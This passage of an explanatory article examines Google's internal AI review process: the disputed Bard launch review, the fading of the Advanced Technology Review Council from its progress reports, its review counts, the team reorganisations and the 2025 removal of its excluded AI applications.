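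Gennai told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and then sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided that a limited experimental launch was appropriate, with continued training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

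Both sides agree that Gennai changed the document, and her point about the reviewers' role is a reason for deleting the recommendation, not a denial that she deleted it. They disagree about the severity of the risks. She could have added new risks and also softened the description of others, but confirming that would require the document, which Google has not published.

The senior leaders were probably the ATRC, although neither Gennai nor Bloomberg named it. Gennai named the same three areas as Google had in its 2021 description of the council, and escalated cases went to the council. If these leaders were the council, the case went through the usual steps, from the reviewers to the head of their team and then to the executives. But the analysis the executives received would no longer have contained the reviewers' advice to stop, so they would have known about it only if someone told them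 separately.

On 21 March, Google opened Bard to some users in the United States and Britain. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) introduced it as "an early experiment". Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, called that label "a PR trick" that let large companies reach millions of customers while avoiding accountability, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT*. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had expected the public to forgive flaws in products if the company called them experiments. Google said it had chosen a limited experiment because of its internal debates about the risks.

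The label also affected what the reviewers could do. In its 2022 report, Google listed AI Test Kitchen, an experiment, among its "AI launches" and said its reviewers gave "launch guidance", which could include approval or a demand for more extensive rework. Under that description, the two reviewers were entitled to an opinion on whether Bard was ready. Gennai called Bard's release a launch in her statement to Bloomberg, so the council's 2021 rule should have applied. Google may well have complied with it, since Bard went through a review and the published rule did not require the reviewers to approve.

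### Whether Pichai overrode the council

One interpretation is that Pichai, the chief executive, overrode the council. Walker's message supports this, since he presented faster releases as something Pichai had already decided. The council's members were also Google executives, so they were poorly placed to resist a priority Pichai had set.

Pichai seems to have changed how much risk the council was supposed to accept and left it to decide individual cases. Neither the Times nor Bloomberg reported that he had reversed a council decision to reject a product. Walker asked the executives for their concerns, and some of them insisted on keeping safety standards. If the same group considered Bard, they attached conditions to its release. The change in accepted risk may have weakened the council more than a single reversal would have, because it affected every later case.

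The other interpretation is that the council weighed the harm of not launching. Google's reviewers were supposed to do this under a risk framework that their team updated in 2022. They estimated a risk by multiplying the size of a possible harm by its likelihood and frequency. They also considered whether a new technology might address an existing problem that would otherwise continue. Google's example was AI that helps medical specialists diagnose disease. Such a tool might raise fairness or privacy concerns, but patients could also suffer if Google withheld it.

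This reasoning could apply to a chatbot. Some people at Google believed that the public should have new technology as soon as possible because feedback would improve it faster. But the framework concerned harm to people who would go without a useful product, not harm to Google from losing customers to a competitor. In the press accounts, the pressure on the council came from ChatGPT, which threatened Google's search business. Google gave a similar explanation in the Wall Street Journal story that Fox Business reprinted, saying that it often reassessed the conditions for releasing products and that, because there was so much excitement, it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect.

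There is no public record of anyone at Google weighing Bard's risks against its benefits to users, although the AI Principles called for this wherever there was a material risk of harm. The council may have done so in private. On the available evidence, though, competition explains the change better than the risk framework does.

Google was cautious before ChatGPT partly because executives worried that a public chatbot could damage the company's reputation and its search advertising business, according to current and former employees. Holding LaMDA back served both the AI Principles and Google's commercial interests, so it is hard to tell from those refusals which the executives put first. After ChatGPT, waiting also had a commercial cost, and Google released Bard within four months.

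## What Google's progress reports disclosed and how they were received

Google has described its AI reviews to the public mainly in yearly reports. The first appeared in 2019, and the fifth, Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), was the last with the AI Principles in its title. Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024), a paper on how the company manages AI risk, followed in May. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) and Google's *Progress Report* (2026) each came out in February. Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president for trust and safety, signed the forewords to the last three.

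### From a named council to several forums

Google named the ATRC in its 2021 and 2022 reports. Afterwards it described senior review in other terms.

| Year | Who carried out senior review | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | "Senior Google executives" | Reviewed complex issues and helped set policies |
| 2020 | "A senior council of Google executives" | Made the final decision on escalated cases and could change or stop a project |
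| 2021 | Advanced Technology Review Council | Took escalated and precedent-setting cases and set policies |
| 2022 | Advanced Technology Review Council | The same, with urgent escalations mentioned separately |
| 2023 | "Senior-management oversight" | Oversaw emerging issues and compliance |
| 2025 | "Executive reviewers" | Made launch decisions and oversaw policies and processes |
| 2026 | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, other launch forums and an AGI Futures Council | Approved or reviewed launches; the AGI Futures Council gave advice |

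In its 2022 report, Google wrote that the ATRC had completed two reviews of LaMDA that year and had put testing and guardrails "above speeding the technology to market". So the council, and not just unnamed executives, helped hold the chatbot back. Google did not explain what the council had been asked to approve. It may have refused a wide release or agreed to the limited trial in AI Test Kitchen. It is also unclear whether these two reviews were among the eleven LaMDA reviews that Google counted elsewhere in the report.

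One of the report's references appears to date from mid-November 2022, so Google was finishing the report at about the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. Shortly afterward, Pichai began pressing for faster launches.

In 2022 Google wrote that the council weighed the ethical risks of certain new applications against "potential business opportunities". In 2023 it no longer named the council, but it used almost the same sentence straight after its reference to senior-management oversight, changing the quoted phrase to "potential social benefits".

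The next example was photorealistic AI images of people. Google considered both the danger of deepfakes and misinformation and the value of such images to small businesses and creators. It decided to release the technology with strict testing, safety classifiers and filters. A year earlier, it had blocked photorealistic faces and declined to release Imagen. The wording suggests that the council, or a senior group that had taken over its work, made the new decision, but Google attributed it only to "we".

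The executive reviewers of 2025 had much the same powers as the council, but Google described them as executives with expertise in responsible AI, whereas it had described the ATRC's members as product, research and business executives. Their reviews also appear among the normal steps before a launch, while the ATRC took exceptional cases. The 2025 report mentions another council, of "senior internal experts in AI responsibility and safety", which gave feedback on a risk assessment of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of molecules. This council sounds more like a group of specialists than like the ATRC.

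By 2026 Google had separated the review of models from the review of products. A forum at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, approved the release of models, according to Google. Products built on those models went through central risk reviews and several forums of their own. The AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council included members of Google's senior management and Alphabet's board. It made recommendations to both groups on long-term opportunities and risks, so it seems to have been advisory. On this account, new models were approved by a forum inside the laboratory that built them rather than by a company-wide committee like the ATRC.

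Google did not present any of these bodies as the ATRC's successor. It did not mention the council in the 2023, 2024 or 2026 documents, or in the governance section of the 2025 report. The council may have continued without publicity, or Google may have closed it or merged it into the newer process.

### What the review counts measured

By December 2018 Google had completed more than 100 reviews. Kent Walker said "most of these cases" had aligned with the principles, VentureBeat reported. Google mentioned "hundreds" of projects in both its 2019 and 2020 reports, and "hundreds" of reviews in 2022. In 2023 Google said it had more than doubled its reviews, to over 500.

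If the last two figures measure the same thing, and the 2023 total was only a little above 500, Google carried out about 250 reviews or fewer in 2022. Its rate in the second half of 2018 was already more than 200 a year, so the number of reviews may have grown little in the four years before it doubled in 2023 because of generative AI.

These totals do not show how much of Google's AI work the reviewers saw, because one project could have many reviews, as LaMDA did, and Google never said how many AI projects it had. By the end of 2023, though, Google wrote that it reviewed all generative AI projects, which went further than the council's 2021 rule covering only large language models.

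To handle the volume, Google set up a company-wide process that checked early product designs against existing laws, expected legislation, technical standards and the AI Principles. Areas that received particular attention included biometrics, surveillance, finance and "affective technology", which deals with human emotions. The ATRC or Google Cloud's committees had earlier refused or paused work in several of these areas.

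Google gave no total for AI Principles reviews in its 2024 paper or its 2026 report. It did, however, publish figures for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system produce harmful results. Google said its Content Adversarial Red Team had completed more than 150 exercises by February 2025, and the 2026 report gave a figure of more than 350 for 2025 alone. These figures measure different work from AI Principles reviews, because red teams look for ways a product can fail, while reviewers could also consider whether Google should offer it at all.

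### Missing refusals and votes

Google's accounts of the council omit how many cases reached it, how many it refused and how any member voted. For reviews in general, the closest thing to a refusal rate is a statement in Google's 2022 report that most reviews ended in approval for launch if the team applied the reviewers' suggestions. Google gave no figure for the rest.

The same report lists three kinds of guidance that reviewers could give before a launch: approval, approval with recommendations, and "more holistic rework". It does not list refusal, although two years earlier Google had described stopping a project as an option for the senior council. Perhaps the central team rarely refused projects outright and left that decision to the executives or to committees such as Google Cloud's. If so, the number of projects the council stopped would be one of the most informative figures Google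 could publish.

Google kept counts for other parts of the programme. In 2022 it had 423 "Principles Pioneers" in 98 offices. These employees volunteered to advise on fairness and human rights. More than 20,000 employees had tried puzzles that tested their memory of the principles. The central team kept a library of past decisions, so Google could probably have counted the council's cases too.

Google chose which cases to describe in its reports. The 2019, 2020 and 2022 reports contain nine case studies in total. In eight, Google went ahead with a product, paper, dataset or other resource, although it sometimes withheld part of the work, such as the model from the deepfake research. In the ninth, it decided not to release its image generators at that time. The 2021 report also described Google Cloud's pause on custom credit products. These examples show that reviews could change or block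 a project, but not how often they did.

In a 2023 case, the reviewers gave conditional approval to Universal Dubbing, which translates a video and alters the speaker's lip movements to match the new soundtrack. Someone could use it to make a convincing deepfake, but research with partners at the University of Arizona found that the dubbed videos helped non-native English speakers learn a language faster. The reviewers approved the project for research and education with strict limits on access, and Google said it would restrict the expanded service to authorised partners.

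Google disclosed less about Bard. In an appendix to its 2023 report, it said that the AI Principles team had assessed the chatbot's risks and that the team's recommendations led to further internal trials and adversarial testing before the first experimental release. It also listed safeguards, including warnings to check Bard's answers, a notice not to rely on it for medical or legal advice, and a button for checking answers with Google Search.

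The appendix's account of the extra testing may well be accurate, but it does not mention that two reviewers had reportedly recommended against the release, or that Jen Gennai had changed their assessment. The dispute had been in the press for months, and Google had introduced the report as including "tough lessons learned".

In a note to the appendix, Google said it was withholding details of its safety strategy and classifiers because they were confidential and commercially sensitive, and because publishing them could expose users to security and safety risks. This is a reasonable argument for not disclosing how a filter works, but a much weaker one for not publishing the number of projects that the council refused.

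### The reorganisation of the review team

After Google moved the Responsible Innovation team to its compliance office in 2022, it tied AI reviews more closely to its general system for managing business risks. In 2023 Google wrote that this system provided a basis for "first-line reviews" of AI issues and would help it comply with new rules, including the European Union's AI Act. Legal duties could give reviewers more leverage over a reluctant product team. But many of the council's known decisions concerned products that were probably legal, which a compliance check might not have stopped.

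Google broke up most of the Responsible Innovation team in early 2024, according to the press account of Gennai's departure. Google described a broader reorganisation in its May 2024 paper. In April it had moved the responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It had also recently moved "other responsibility teams" into trust and safety, where it was investing in AI testing. These presumably included the former Responsible Innovation staff, but Google did not name their team or mention Gennai.

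Google argued that the changes made accountability clearer and strengthened the links between models, products and users. Reviewers who work near the developers can find problems earlier, when they are easier to fix. They may also find it harder to oppose a launch if they report to the people responsible for it. How much this matters depends on who can overrule them, which Google did not explain in the paper.

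### The end of the excluded applications

Google's 2023 report still listed the four kinds of AI application the company would not pursue, with a notice that the list "may evolve". In 2022, Google's human rights team and BSR had surveyed international standards on surveillance to work out how to apply one of these exclusions. Google concluded that any acceptable use had to meet at least four tests: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality.

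The central team turned these findings into a trial framework. Reviewers first considered what the technology was for, since watching a home raises different issues from watching a public square, and then whether the user was a government, a company or an individual. Finally, they looked for safeguards, such as a contract requiring the customer to blur faces, or monitoring by an independent organisation. Google used the framework to review Dynamic World, a dataset that tracks land use from satellite images, and said it had been pivotal in explaining how the dataset's social benefit outweighed its potential for harm.

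In February 2025 Google removed the whole list of exclusions, including those on weapons and surveillance. In the foreword to that month's report, Google said AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used daily, and that the updated principles reflected what it was learning as AI advanced. The foreword did not mention the removal of the exclusions. A year later Google said it had updated the principles to reflect its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks".

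The 2025 report describes the core of the new principles as pursuing AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. The 2018 principles included a similar test, but they also excluded some kinds of projects regardless of their benefits. If reviewers decided that a project was a weapon, they did not have to consider its benefits. Under the new text, they could weigh those benefits against the risks, subject to a general reference to international law and human rights. The change probably gave senior executives more discretion, since fewer projects were ruled out from the start.

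### Outside criticism and praise

Critics of the 2018 principles wanted Google to add independent oversight and human rights impact assessments. Google later commissioned one such assessment from BSR, but Google's outside advisory council, ATEAC, never met. The executives who decided the hardest cases had no independent body above them, apart from Alphabet's own board.

Project Dragonfly, the censored search product for China, had also shown that reviewers could not restrain a project that never reached them. By 2020 the central team was also looking for risky projects itself. This addressed part of the problem, but Google did not say whether executives could still exempt a project from review.

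Much of the praise that Google cites is for its tools. Google researchers proposed model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose, performance and limits. A research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, named them as a best practice, and they received a Harvard Kennedy School award in 2020. OpenAI and Salesforce also adopted them. Several Berkeley courses used a business school case study on how Google put the principles into practice. The case study shows academic interest in the process, but it is weak evidence of independent approval because Google helped develop it.

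Outside assessors have also looked at how Google manages AI. In 2024 Google Cloud began working with Coalfire, a cybersecurity firm, to assess its AI risk management. By February 2025 it had received a rating of "mature", and the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace had certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. These results suggest that Google had working procedures, but they are not judgements on particular launches.

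Google became more open about some launch decisions. When it released Gemini 3 in 2025, it published a report on how it had tested the model for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks, and why it considered the model safe to release. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from outside evaluators, including Apollo Research. But for most of the ATRC's known decisions, Google published only a sentence or two, with no evidence that an outsider could check.
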